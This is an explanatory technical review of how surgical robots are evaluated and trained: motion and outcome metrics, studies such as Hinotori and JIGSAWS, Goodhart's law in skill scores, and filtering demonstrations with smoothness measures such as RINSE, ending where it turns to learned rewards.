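Outcome metrics work well for judging robots because they measure only the result, however the robot achieved it. For example, the developers of a robot that joined two ends of bowel in live pigs measured the pressure at which the join leaked and how much it narrowed the bowel. The drawback is that leak pressure can't be used to judge a robot that cuts out tumours.

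Accuracy in locating the needle hardly matters when assessing surgeons, who can generally see where it is. A robot has to work this out from camera images, and if it is wrong by a few millimetres, everything it does afterwards is wrong too. But accuracy isn't enough, because a robot can locate the needle exactly and still push it into the wrong place.

Force gets a high score because too much damages tissue and too little leaves a knot loose. Reaction time becomes crucial from level 3 upwards, where the robot has to detect a problem and either deal with it or return control to the surgeon.

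Path length and speed score low because an engineer can lengthen or shorten a robot's path in software with little effect on the result. Comparing the robot's path with an expert's can also mislead, because the expert's path reflects the limits of a human arm and the robot may have a better route. Jerk gives some indication of people's motor skills, because their movements become smoother with practice, but Nagy and Haidegger call it "a highly human-specific metric". It scores as high as path length only because it is easy to compare across tasks.

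Completion time is only partly suitable for judging a robot. A slow surgeon may be hesitating, whereas a robot may be slow because someone set a low speed limit. But patients benefit from a shorter operation either way.

Researchers still use smoothness as evidence that a robot performs well. Axel Krieger helped develop SRT-H, a robot that clips and cuts the duct and artery of the gallbladder. He told Science Friday that the robot had moved more slowly but more smoothly than an expert surgeon. Krieger called this an early indication that it was getting on par with an expert, though the comparison was small and involved just one surgeon. The team had also deliberately run the robot slowly so that they could intervene. Better evidence is that the robot completed the task on all eight pig specimens.

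*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets the user set the maximum jerk and slows any movement that would exceed this limit. The paper also compares the smoothness of the instrument's motion with that of the JIGSAWS knot-tying recordings, on a scale where values closer to zero mean smoother motion. The platform scored about −2 on a phantom and −4 in live pigs, compared with −5 for JIGSAWS.

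They used this to check that their recordings were in a normal range, which is reasonable. But they also described it as "expert-level smoothness", which seems unjustified because smoothness depends partly on a setting. Their other results are more convincing. The instrument's shaft stayed within a millimetre of its pivot point at the incision, and a policy trained on the data succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts.

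Jerk may be more useful than Nagy and Haidegger allow when a robot runs a learned policy, because the roughness of its motion then depends on training as well as on any limits in the controller. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines how such policies perform tabletop tasks when researchers disturb their inputs. It measures path length and jerk, including the 95th percentile of jerk, which reveals rough moments that an average would hide. Two policies with the same success rate can produce very different motion, and a sudden rise in jerk could be an early warning of a problem. These comparisons are between robots, so jerk need not mean the same thing in a robot as in a surgeon.

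### Movement and expertise in 98 operations

The best recent evidence for motion metrics is the Hinotori study by Ueki and colleagues, which covers the stitching of the bladder to the urethra. Of 132 consecutive operations at Kobe University Hospital, the study includes the 98 with complete recordings, performed by sixteen surgeons. Certified proctors did 68 of these and other surgeons did 30, though one surgeon did 16 of those 30.

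The robot recorded the position of each hand controller once a second. The team calculated 25 features from these positions, and 15 differed significantly between proctors and the rest after correction for multiple tests. They measured the size of each difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. A value above 0.8 counts as large. Cohen's *d* was about 1.3 for completion time and for rescaled jerk, 1.04 for the variability of right-hand speed, and 0.80 for the left hand's path length.

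A model using all 25 features reached an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89. Given a random operation by a proctor and another by a non-proctor, the model scores the proctor's higher 89% of the time. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5. When the team tested the model on new surgeons, the AUC fell to 0.57, so the model had partly learned to recognise individuals. A single feature, left peak density, did much better on new surgeons, at 0.87.

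Peak density is the number of times per second that the hand's speed reaches a local peak. It had the largest effect size of any measure, 1.62. Proctors averaged 0.087 peaks per second with the left hand, or about one every 11.5 seconds, while the others averaged 0.079, or about one every 12.7 seconds. Ueki and colleagues think the peaks may correspond to repeated actions such as driving the needle and repositioning the hand. But they warn against treating high peak density alone as a sign of skilful rhythm, because mechanical or inefficient movement could produce the same peaks.

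A robot could meet thresholds for skilled human movement without touching the patient. Ueki and colleagues suggest three provisional thresholds for proctor-level movement, to be tested on surgeons: left peak density above 0.082, rescaled jerk below 550,000, and speed variability (standard deviation divided by mean) below 1.10. An instrument that swung gently back and forth in empty air for 45 minutes, reversing every 11.5 seconds, would meet all three, with a peak density of 0.087, a rescaled jerk of about 8,000 and a speed variability of 0.48.

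The links with clinical outcomes were much weaker than the links with expertise. Longer paths were associated with more blood loss, but path length explained only about 11% of the variation (correlation 0.33). Three months after surgery, 46% of the proctors' patients no longer needed incontinence pads, compared with 23% of the other surgeons' patients (*p* = 0.058). By six months the figures were 59% and 53%. Leaks occurred in four of the proctors' 68 operations and one of the other 30, too few to draw a conclusion.

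Peak density, the best indicator of expertise, had almost no relationship with recovery at three months (effect size 0.016). Path length was more strongly related to recovery, with effect sizes slightly above 0.5 at six months, but this was one of many comparisons in an exploratory analysis.

A larger study of robotic gallbladder dissection shows a similar gap. *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026), in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, reports that motion data from 234 dissections scored 0.97 out of 1 for telling attending surgeons from trainees, but only 0.72 for predicting outcomes. Clinical details about the case also scored 0.72 for outcomes, and combining the two raised the score to 0.75.

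### Conflicting results from other measures

In JIGSAWS, highly rated surgeons do not always move their instruments a short distance, which weakens the case for having a robot copy short paths. Lefor and colleagues calculated time, path length and number of movements for all the recordings and compared them with the ratings. In suturing, the highly rated intermediates moved the left instrument 3.1 metres in 63 separate movements, while the low-rated experts moved it 1.7 metres in 15.

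Across the suturing recordings, more left-hand movements went with higher ratings (correlation 0.45). The correlation between left-hand path length and ratings was only 0.11. Time was somewhat more useful. Its correlation with ratings was −0.69 in knot-tying, but only −0.34 in suturing and −0.30 in needle-passing. In needle-passing, none of the metrics significantly separated novices from experts.

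With only eight participants, one person's habits can change these numbers. The path lengths also look odd, since the novices' right instruments were recorded as moving a tenth as far as their left ones, although everyone was right-handed. Lefor and colleagues could not explain why their path lengths differed from those in an earlier analysis. But if the metrics can't reliably rank eight people on a practice pad, they are a weak basis for judging a robot.

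Smoothness poses a different problem because its measurement depends on the formula used. *Motion Smoothness-Based Assessment of Surgical Expertise* (Aghazadeh, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared three formulas on the same movements. Four surgeons, five residents and nine novices moved pegs and a rubber band in a box that simulates keyhole surgery, while cameras tracked their instruments 120 times a second.

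Average jerk separated the skill levels in only one case, the non-dominant hand in one peg task, where experts had higher average jerk than novices. Dimensionless jerk separated experts from novices in every task and for both hands. A new measure, the frequency below which 95% of the power in the position signal lies, did the same. Hand tremor raises this frequency by adding high-frequency motion.

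Aghazadeh and colleagues recommend dimensionless jerk and the frequency measure for assessing surgeons, and their results support that. Both measures have drawbacks when used to judge a robot. The frequency measure, like raw jerk, gives slower motion a better score, because every frequency halves when the robot follows the same path at half speed.

Dimensionless jerk avoids this, but it heavily penalises pauses. Suppose a robot moves for ten seconds, starting and ending at rest, and then waits ten seconds for the surgeon to check the camera image. The total squared jerk and the path length stay the same, but the duration *T* doubles. Since the formula contains $T^5$, the dimensionless jerk goes up by a factor of 32, and the robot looks much worse even though the pause was sensible. Its average jerk is halved, so by that measure it looks better.

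### A score that favours the path beside a vessel

Suppose researchers use recordings of surgeons to fit a simple skill score for moving an instrument from one place to another:

$$S = 100 - t - \frac{L}{2}$$

where *t* is the time in seconds and *L* is the path length in centimetres. There is a blood vessel near the straight route, and every surgeon in the recordings goes around it with 10 mm to spare. A good surgeon does this in 7 seconds with a 12 cm path and scores 87. A clumsy one takes 15 seconds and 20 cm and scores 75. As a way of grading surgeons, the score works well.

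A robot that uses the same score to choose a path has another option. It can go directly, which takes 4 seconds and 8 cm but passes 1 mm from the vessel:

$$S_{\text{direct}} = 100 - 4 - 4 = 92, \qquad S_{\text{detour}} = 100 - 7 - 6 = 87$$

The robot therefore goes past the vessel with a millimetre to spare, where a small error in its position could cause a bleed.

The obvious repair is to add the distance from the vessel, *d*, in millimetres, with a weight *w*:

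$$S = 100 - t - \frac{L}{2} + w(d - 10)$$

But the recordings cannot determine *w*, because every surgeon kept 10 mm away, which makes the new term zero for all of them whatever the value of *w*. The detour still scores 87 and the direct path now scores $92 - 9w$, so the robot chooses the detour only if *w* is more than about 0.56.

A neural network has the same difficulty, even if its input includes video that shows the vessel. Good and poor surgeons alike kept clear of the vessel in the training data, so training did not teach the network that this matters. A network is particularly likely to miss the most important rules, because even beginners follow them.

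### Correlation with skill and causes of good results

A measure can separate good surgeons from poor ones and still be a bad target for a robot. To be useful for grading, it only has to correlate with skill among people who operate in roughly normal ways. It is a good target only if changing it would itself improve the result of the operation.

The difference is easy to see in a small model. Let *K* be a surgeon's judgement and care, *L* the path length and *Q* the quality of the result. Leaving out constants,

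$$L = -aK + u, \qquad Q = bK - cL + v$$

where *u* and *v* are random variation. Better judgement shortens the path by *a* and improves the result directly by *b*. The number *c* is how much a shorter path helps by itself. If researchers plot quality against path length for many surgeons, the slope is

$$-\left(c + \frac{ab\,\mathrm{Var}(K)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\right)$$

If $a = 2$, $b = 3$, $\mathrm{Var}(K) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(L) = 5$ and $c = 0$, then among surgeons each centimetre less of path is associated with a result 1.2 points better. But shortening the robot's path by a centimetre improves the result by $c$, which is zero here. The surgeons' good results came from their judgement, which a shorter path does not give the robot.

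*Embedded Agency* (2019) and other works on optimisation discuss this under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a version called causal Goodhart, in which a measure correlates with a goal but does not cause it. The vessel example also involves what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held. No surgeon in the recordings took the direct path, and training a robot to maximise a score makes it more likely to move outside the range of the recordings.

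*Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* reports that, among urologists in Michigan who removed part of a kidney, those with higher skill ratings had fewer patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, and fewer readmissions. But some of the rated steps had no obvious way of affecting the outcome. For example, how neatly a surgeon separates the kidney from the surrounding tissue may not directly affect whether the cut around the tumour leaves cancer behind. The paper's explanation is that skill in one step indicates how good the surgeon is overall.

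Other steps more plausibly affect the outcome. In prostate removal, for example, it makes sense that better stitches would lead to a better join. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* used SAIS, a system that rates skill from video, to assess how surgeons drove the needle during this operation. The odds of regaining continence within three months were 1.31 times as high when SAIS rated the needle driving as high-skill. However, that estimate counted several clips from the same operation separately. With one result per operation, the odds ratio was 1.89, but its confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.76, which includes 1, or no effect.

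Even human ratings of surgical skill do not consistently predict patients' outcomes. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, describes one study of stomach removal in which a low OSATS score was associated with 6.5 times the odds of a bad short-term outcome. Another study found no difference in outcomes between patients of surgeons rated in the top quarter and patients of those rated in the bottom quarter.

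*c* is not necessarily zero for every motion metric. A sudden jerk while the instrument is holding tissue could well tear it, and in microsurgery a tremor can do real damage. Nagy and Haidegger give jerk the minimum score for clinical importance, which seems too low in those cases. With a robot, an engineer can test the effect of jerk by running the same stitch on a phantom at several jerk limits and measuring what happens to the tissue. The same test isn't possible with surgeons, who can't make their motion 20% jerkier while keeping everything else the same.

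### Adding force, damage and outcomes

A supporter of learned scores could reply that these examples just use a poor score. If path length and jerk leave out the patient, researchers should add the force on the tissue, the damage done and the eventual outcome. This is a good reply, and the results with force are encouraging. *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025) compared two learned policies for pulling tissue aside, one with force measurements and one without. The policy with force data succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts and the other in 13. The policy without force data also applied 62% more force on average. The experiment used force as an input to the policy, not as part of a skill score, but it shows how much a robot's performance can suffer when it has only images and positions.

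Force sensors are hard to fit into small instruments that must survive sterilisation, though this is becoming less of an obstacle. *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* describes instruments that measure the force on tissue and a robot that logs it. In September 2026, Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on the da Vinci 5, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Older recordings, including JIGSAWS, have no force data, so researchers would need to collect new ones.

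For a force measure to be useful, they would also need to determine a suitable range for each step and type of tissue. Less force is not always better, since an instrument that never touches the patient applies none. Tightening a knot requires more force than holding a piece of bowel.

Damage is harder to measure automatically, so people usually have to define and count it. *Development and validation of objective performance metrics for robot-assisted basic surgical skills* shows how much work this takes for one exercise, using a robot to join pieces of chicken tissue. Seven experts drafted a list of errors, and a panel of 14 revised it until everyone agreed on 20 errors and four critical errors. Two reviewers then scored videos of 12 experts and 12 novices without knowing who was operating.

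Among the people who made no critical errors, novices took 25 minutes and made 12.3 errors on average, while experts took 11 minutes and made 8.1 errors. Time separated the groups much more clearly than errors did, so someone who only wanted to tell experts from novices might measure only time. That would be the wrong choice for a robot, because it can be as fast as its motors allow and the errors are what hurt the patient.

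Clinical outcomes are closest to what matters, but they come late and depend on much besides the surgeon's movements. Nagy and Haidegger mention that an expert may have a higher death rate than a beginner because experts take on sicker patients. Researchers would have to adjust for this before using outcomes in a score. Data on rare complications are also very limited. Ueki and colleagues had five leaks in 98 operations, and a leak does not show which stitch was at fault. Physical tests of the finished work, such as measuring the pig bowel's leak pressure, are a useful compromise because they give a result right away and depend on the stitches themselves.

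Even with these measurements, the problem from the vessel example remains. Researchers can fit a weight for force or clearance only if the data includes cases with too much force or too little clearance, and they can't ask surgeons to injure patients to provide them. They could get such cases from simulators, phantoms, animal tissue, or recordings of real mistakes. Otherwise a person has to choose the weight, which means deciding how many seconds of operating time are worth one newton of extra pull on an artery.

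## Choosing which demonstrations a robot learns from

A skill score that would be a poor goal for a robot may still help engineers choose which recordings the robot learns from. They would use it only to rank performances by people, so they would never need it to evaluate a path that no surgeon would take, like the one a millimetre from the blood vessel. However, leaving out the low-scoring recordings could remove something the robot needs to learn.

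RINSE (Ranking and Indexing Smooth Examples), a method from April 2026, drops jerky demonstrations and trains the robot on the smooth ones. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, learned from thousands of recordings in which a person deliberately started from a mistake and then fixed it. The two approaches may not both be right.

### The noise floor

The case for filtering starts from the error that imitation learning tries to reduce, which here is the squared difference between the policy's movement $\pi(s)$ in a state *s* and the movement *a* that the person made. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, the paper that introduces RINSE, split the average of this error into two parts:

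$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert \pi(s)-\mu(s)\rVert^2}_{\text{policy error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)\big]}_{\text{noise floor}}$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average movement people made in state *s*. Training can reduce the policy error, but no policy can reduce the noise floor, which is how much people's movements differed in the same state. If one person moves the needle 2 mm and another moves it 4 mm from the same position, the best single prediction is 3 mm. It is off by 1 mm each time, so the average squared error can't fall below 1 mm².

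Now suppose half the recordings are careful, with a variance of 1, and half are clumsy, with a variance of 9. The noise floor is

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 9 = 5$$

and dropping the clumsy half brings it down to 1. The price is half the data, which makes the policy's estimate of the average less reliable. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the trade-off roughly as

$$\text{error}(k) \approx \sigma^2(k) + \frac{C\,d}{kT}$$

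where *k* is the number of demonstrations kept, *T* is their length, *d* is the complexity of the policy and *C* is a constant. As engineers drop the noisiest recordings, the first term falls and the second rises, so the best number to keep is often somewhere in between.

This argument is incomplete, because a high noise floor does not in itself make a robot move badly. In the needle example, a policy that always outputs 3 mm has no policy error, and it works well if 3 mm is the right distance. Noise does harm indirectly, because the policy needs more data to find the average, and clumsy people's average may also be wrong. RINSE's main experiments also used diffusion policies, which learn the range of movements people made in each situation and pick from it, so they can reproduce the clumsy ones.

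Kulkarni and colleagues add that small errors build up over a long task. In the standard worst-case bound, the loss in performance grows with the square of the number of steps. They give this as a reason to filter demonstrations, not as proof that filtering works.

Lower imitation error is not good evidence of safer behaviour. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix and compared versions of its policy in a simulator. As they let training adjust more of the image-processing network, the imitation error on unseen recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts in which an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

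Some disagreement between demonstrators is also harmless. Surgeons who pass a vessel on different sides raise the noise floor, but both routes are fine, and there is no reason for a smoothness filter to drop either.

### Two measures of smoothness

RINSE uses roughness as a stand-in for clumsiness, on the grounds that skilled human movement is smooth. Its first measure, spectral arc length, comes from rehabilitation medicine. The software calculates the speed of the robot's hand at each moment and breaks this signal into waves of different frequencies. Gradual changes in speed show up at low frequencies, and tremor and quick corrections at high ones. It then plots the strength of each frequency on a logarithmic scale and measures the length of the curve:

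$$SAL = -\sum_{k}\sqrt{(\Delta f)^2+(\Delta L_k)^2}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the gap between neighbouring frequencies, and $\Delta L_k$ is the change in the logarithm of the strength across the *k*-th gap. Because of the minus sign, a score closer to zero means smoother motion.

For example, if the log-strengths at four frequencies 0.1 Hz apart are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the curve has a length of 3.0 and the score is −3.0. If they are 4, 1, 4 and 1, the curve starts and ends at the same heights as before but has a length of 9.0, so the score is −9.0.

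The sum has one term for every frequency, and a longer recording contains more frequencies, so a noisy recording tends to score worse the longer it lasts. Oddly, a hand that stays still except for a single sudden jolt gets the best possible score, because its perfectly flat spectrum gives the shortest possible curve. This hardly matters for ranking people, since nobody demonstrates a task that way, but it would matter if a robot's motion were optimised for the score.

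The second measure, trajectory-envelope distance, allows for the fact that good demonstrations have abrupt moments, such as when the gripper closes on an object. The software splits the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a simple smooth curve to each piece, and pairs the recorded points with points on the curve by time warping. The score is the average distance between the pairs:

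$$d_{TED} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(t,s)\in P} d(z_t,\tilde z_s)$$

where *P* is the set of pairs, $z_t$ is the recorded position and angle of the hand, and $\tilde z_s$ is the matching point on the smooth curve. Lower is smoother.

This would need some changes for suturing, because the gripper holds the needle the whole time it passes through tissue. Gripper contact therefore does not mark when the needle goes in, but a force sensor might.

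### Results of filtering

Kulkarni and colleagues tested RINSE on ordinary robot tasks, none of them surgical. These are the success rates for some of them:

| Task | Demonstrations kept | Chosen by spectral arc length | Chosen by envelope distance | All demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed transport (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 55% | 46% | 39% |
| Hanging a tool (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 71% | 58% | 63% |
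| Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| Pushing a block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Pick and place (real robot) | 40 of 80 | 68% | 76% | 76% |

The paper's main results are gains of 16 percentage points on transport and 20 on pushing a block. On the real robot, a 20-point gain means five more successes in 25 attempts, which could be chance. But random subsets of 100 recordings averaged only 59%, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

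The best evidence that the ranking is useful comes from 100 recordings of the nut task by the better operators. A policy trained on the half that scored best on envelope distance succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained on the other half.

Filtering did not always help. In the tool task, filtering by one measure added eight points and by the other took away five, and an engineer would not know beforehand which to use. Filtering did not improve results in pick and place, perhaps because those recordings were already fairly clean.

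Both measures also depend on the equipment. Recordings made by moving the robot's arm by hand scored smoothest, followed by those made with virtual-reality controllers and then a 3D mouse. Policies trained on these recordings ranked in the same order by success rate, so the scores were useful. But if researchers pool surgical recordings from several robots, a smoothness filter might select for the quality of the console rather than the skill of the surgeon.

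A month later, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) proposed a rival metric in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. They rank demonstrations by total spectral power, with less power counting as better. They criticise path length because it depends on where the objects are. Someone who starts further from the target has a longer path, however well they do the task. In their comparisons, neither path length nor jerk tracked quality consistently.

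Their filter worked well on recordings by untrained people. With half the recordings dropped, a simulated robot's success at moving a can rose from 31% to 86%, compared with 71% when they used human quality labels to choose which recordings to drop. When the policy had to work from camera images, success rose only from 5% to 21%. They also asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. Dropping 40% of each person's recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%.

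It's doubtful that the metric works for the reason they give, which is that clumsy movements contain more high frequencies. They add up the power of the position signal over all frequencies, and by a standard result called Parseval's theorem,

$$\sum_{\Omega}|X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

where $x(t)$ is the position of the hand at sample *t*, *T* is the number of samples, and $X(\Omega)$ is the strength of the signal at frequency Ω. The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the positions. Someone could shuffle the samples at random, so that the hand leapt wildly about, and the total would stay the same.

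Unless the software processes the signal in a way the definition omits, the metric measures how long the recording lasts and how far the hand is from the origin of the coordinates. That distance, like path length, depends on where the objects are. Duration probably explains the good results, because the untrained people's recordings were longer and full of trial and error. In surgery, a filter like this would probably drop the recordings in which someone missed and tried again.

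### Expert and non-expert demonstrations

Engineers can choose who records the demonstrations instead of scoring each recording. Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, using a simulated task of picking up a needle and moving it to a target. Their experts were four medical students with training in robotic surgery, and their non-experts were four engineering students who had practised on the simulator. Each group recorded 100 successful demonstrations. A script that moved the instrument in straight lines between points produced another 100.

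The robot first learned to imitate one set of demonstrations, then practised by reinforcement learning that still favoured movements close to the demonstrated ones. Long and colleagues measured its success halfway through training, at 50 epochs (rounds of 40 attempts), and again at 100.

| Demonstrations | Average steps | Average path | Success at 50 epochs | Success at 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
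| Experts | 113 | 12.1 cm | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Non-experts | 117 | 12.5 cm | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| Script | 109 | 11.7 cm | 43.2% | 93.2% |

Filtering demonstrations by time or path length would have selected the script's, which produced the worst policy halfway through training. The experts' paths were on average only 4 mm shorter than the non-experts', yet at 50 epochs the policy trained on the experts' demonstrations had a success rate 23 percentage points higher. The experts' demonstrations were useful in some way that average time and path length don't capture.

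In Zhou and colleagues' suturing study, demonstrations from people with surgical training also generalised better. But both studies are small, and four medical students are a modest standard of expertise.

### SRT-H: learning from staged mistakes

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot designed to get through a long procedure even when some of its movements go wrong. The robot did the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does the same with the artery. With the moves back to a home position in between, that makes 17 steps. If each step had a 95% chance of success and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would finish only 42% of the time.

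SRT-H has two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy uses the five latest endoscope images to choose the next step and describe it in words. It also outputs a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, a correction such as moving the left gripper closer to the camera. The low-level policy receives either the step or the correction, depending on the flag. It uses this instruction and images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments to produce roughly the next two seconds of motion.

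According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the high-level policy predicted the right step 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but it chose the right one of 18 corrections only 70% of the time. A wrong choice doesn't necessarily ruin the operation, because the policy chooses again three seconds later.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contains 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, about 20 hours in all, from 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants, who were not surgeons and had no clinical jobs, made the recordings after a surgical resident had trained them. One assistant made 94% of the recordings. To get many recordings from each organ, the assistants used clips that did not lock and closed the scissors only partly until the last attempt.

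For the recovery demonstrations, the assistants put the instruments in the wrong place on purpose, then showed how to correct the error and finish the step. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives missed grasps and misaligned grippers as examples of these errors.

Hansen and colleagues reviewed every demonstration for correctness, but not for skill, and trimmed irrelevant parts. They looked closely at the 20 shortest and 20 longest demonstrations, by both time and path length, and found that all of them were correct. Filtering out demonstrations with long paths would therefore have discarded good data. They excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, so the robot had no examples of these cases.

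The correction flag also offers a way to lower the noise floor without dropping anything. Suppose that in two recordings the camera shows nearly the same scene, but one person moves straight ahead and the other moves 4 mm to the left to fix an error. Without further information the best answer is 2 mm to the left, which is wrong for both, and the variance is 4. If the policy also receives the instruction *c* that goes with each recording, it can output the right movement in both cases and the variance is zero. In general,

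$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s,c)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)\big]$$

so an extra label can never raise the noise floor, and a good one lowers it.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that were not used in its training, without anyone taking over the controls. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse would. Eight successes are too few to rule out a considerable failure rate. *SutureBot* also describes the tasks as requiring notably less dexterity than suturing.

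In the comparison that Krieger mentioned to Science Friday, the robot also moved its instruments a shorter distance than the surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Both made the motions of clipping and cutting with instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The comparison shows that a robot can move smoothly after learning from data that is more than a quarter recoveries, mostly recorded by one person who was not a surgeon. It provides little evidence about surgical quality.

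### Newer ways to get demonstrations

Most related work in 2026 is about using fewer demonstrations or finding ones that are easier to collect. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used only 120 demonstrations to teach a robot to grasp a piece of bowel where the surgeon points, pull it straight and keep it taut. They labelled five phases of the task, such as holding and pulling, and trained a separate part of the network for each. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a phantom, compared with 10 of 20 for the same policy without the separate parts. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on real pig bowel, without further training.

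Other groups learn from surgical video, which is plentiful but doesn't come with recorded data on the instruments' motion. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned to predict what happens next in surgical videos and trained it on a fixed set of demonstrations with recorded motion. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8%.

In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and estimate the motion from the video. They trained policies on both phantom demonstrations and the videos, and report that this substantially improved performance on real tissue in both tasks, picking up a needle and cutting the duct or artery.

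The estimated positions are off by an average of 6.3 mm for the needle driver and 9.5 mm for the scissors. The estimation software penalises abrupt changes in motion, and the training process clips unusually large movements. Both are sensible ways to reduce errors, but they could also smooth out a surgeon's quick corrections. If engineers ranked such recordings by smoothness, the ranking would partly reflect the software's effect on the recorded motion.

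Yee and colleagues avoided this by fixing small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments. They kept 849 of 1,003 recordings on live rabbits, dropping those that had problems such as lost sensor data or weren't part of the procedure. They did not filter by skill. They then tested the robot on four other live rabbits. In three, it went from grasping the appendix to cutting it off without the surgeon touching the instruments, though the surgeon pressed a key to signal the next phase to the policy. In the fourth, the arm's controller stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

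### What a smoothness filter might remove

The needle-picking study by Long and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that robots learn to recover from mistakes from human demonstrations. After 50 epochs of training, policies trained on human demonstrations could grasp again after missing the needle and finish the task, while policies trained on scripted ones could not grasp it again after a miss. The scripted movements were quick, direct and presumably very smooth, so they are close to what a strict smoothness filter would keep. But Long and colleagues observed the difference in recovery by watching videos, and did not report how often each policy recovered.

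The filtering experiments seem to be evidence against this. Discarding the rougher recordings should have lowered success if they contained something essential, but on most tasks success held steady or rose. The rough recordings may have contained mostly tremor and aimless hesitation, with few useful corrections, or 50 smooth demonstrations may still have included enough recoveries. The tests also started from ordinary positions and measured only whether the robot finished, so they could not show how well it handled a serious mistake.

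Filtering can remove demonstrations the robot needs. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the recordings left after filtering must still cover the situations the robot will meet. Sojib and colleagues value the recovery strategies in non-expert data, which is one reason their metric ignores whether the person completed the task.

Filtering demonstrations can make a robot better at individual movements but less likely to complete a whole procedure. Suppose a robot trained on all the data fails 10% of its grasps but recovers from seven in ten of those failures, so it completes 97% of steps. A robot trained on filtered data fails only 5% of its grasps but can't recover, because the filter removed the examples of recovery, so it completes 95%. The second robot does better in a test of single grasps, but it would finish a 17-step procedure only 42% of the time, compared with 60% for the first.

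Smoothness filters could also remove the most difficult operations. *Quantifying surgical complexity* (Tindal, Ballo et al., 2026) analysed videos of 54 robotic gallbladder removals. While surgeons were freeing the duct and artery, the spectral arc length of their main instrument, which is more negative when motion is less smooth, averaged about −70,600 in complex cases and −35,700 in standard ones. The complex cases had more inflammation, so a robot trained on only the smoothest recordings would tend to learn from easier patients.

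Part of that gap may come from the method. Tindal and colleagues counted a case as complex if a key step took much longer than that surgeon's average, and spectral arc length can get worse simply because a recording is longer. Filtering demonstrations by this measure would still discard the long, difficult cases first.

SRT-H's staged recoveries avoid much of this conflict. When a surgeon misses a needle and tries again, the recording contains a mistake and a correction, and the robot should learn only the correction. Keeping the whole recording teaches the robot the mistake as well, and dropping it loses the correction. The SRT-H recordings start with the instrument already in the wrong place, so they contain only the correction. They may also be smooth, so a filter like RINSE might keep them. Engineers could do something similar with recordings of real operations by cutting out the mistake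 and labelling what follows as a recovery, but someone would have to find the mistakes first.

Researchers could start checking this without a robot, because the ImitateCholec data is public and stores recoveries in separate folders. They could score all 18,343 demonstrations with both RINSE measures, rank each against other recordings of the same step, and count how many recoveries are in the smoothest half. If far fewer than half are, the filter is selectively removing recoveries. If about half are, the filter isn't selectively removing staged recoveries, and the remaining concern is corrections made in real operations.

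To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same policy on three equal-sized sets of recordings: a random selection, the smoothest recordings, and the smoothest ordinary recordings plus a fixed share of labelled recoveries. Each version would attempt the task on animal tissue, both from normal starting positions and from staged failures such as a missed grasp or a slipped needle. If one version recovered 80% of the time and another 40%, about 25 staged failures for each would usually be enough to show the difference. The researchers should also record how hard the robot pulls and whether it tears the tissue, because ripping a needle out would injure a patient and should not count as a recovery.

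## Training a robot to maximise a learned score

An engineer can use a skill score once, to filter recorded demonstrations, or as a reward function throughout training, while the robot learns to score higher over thousands or millions of attempts.

Researchers have tried versions of this method on three surgical problems: cutting tissue with an electrically heated tool, steering a camera in a training simulator, and handling small objects such as needles. None of the experiments used surgeons' skill ratings as the reward, so they test the method more than they test surgical skill scores.

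### Turning rankings into a reward

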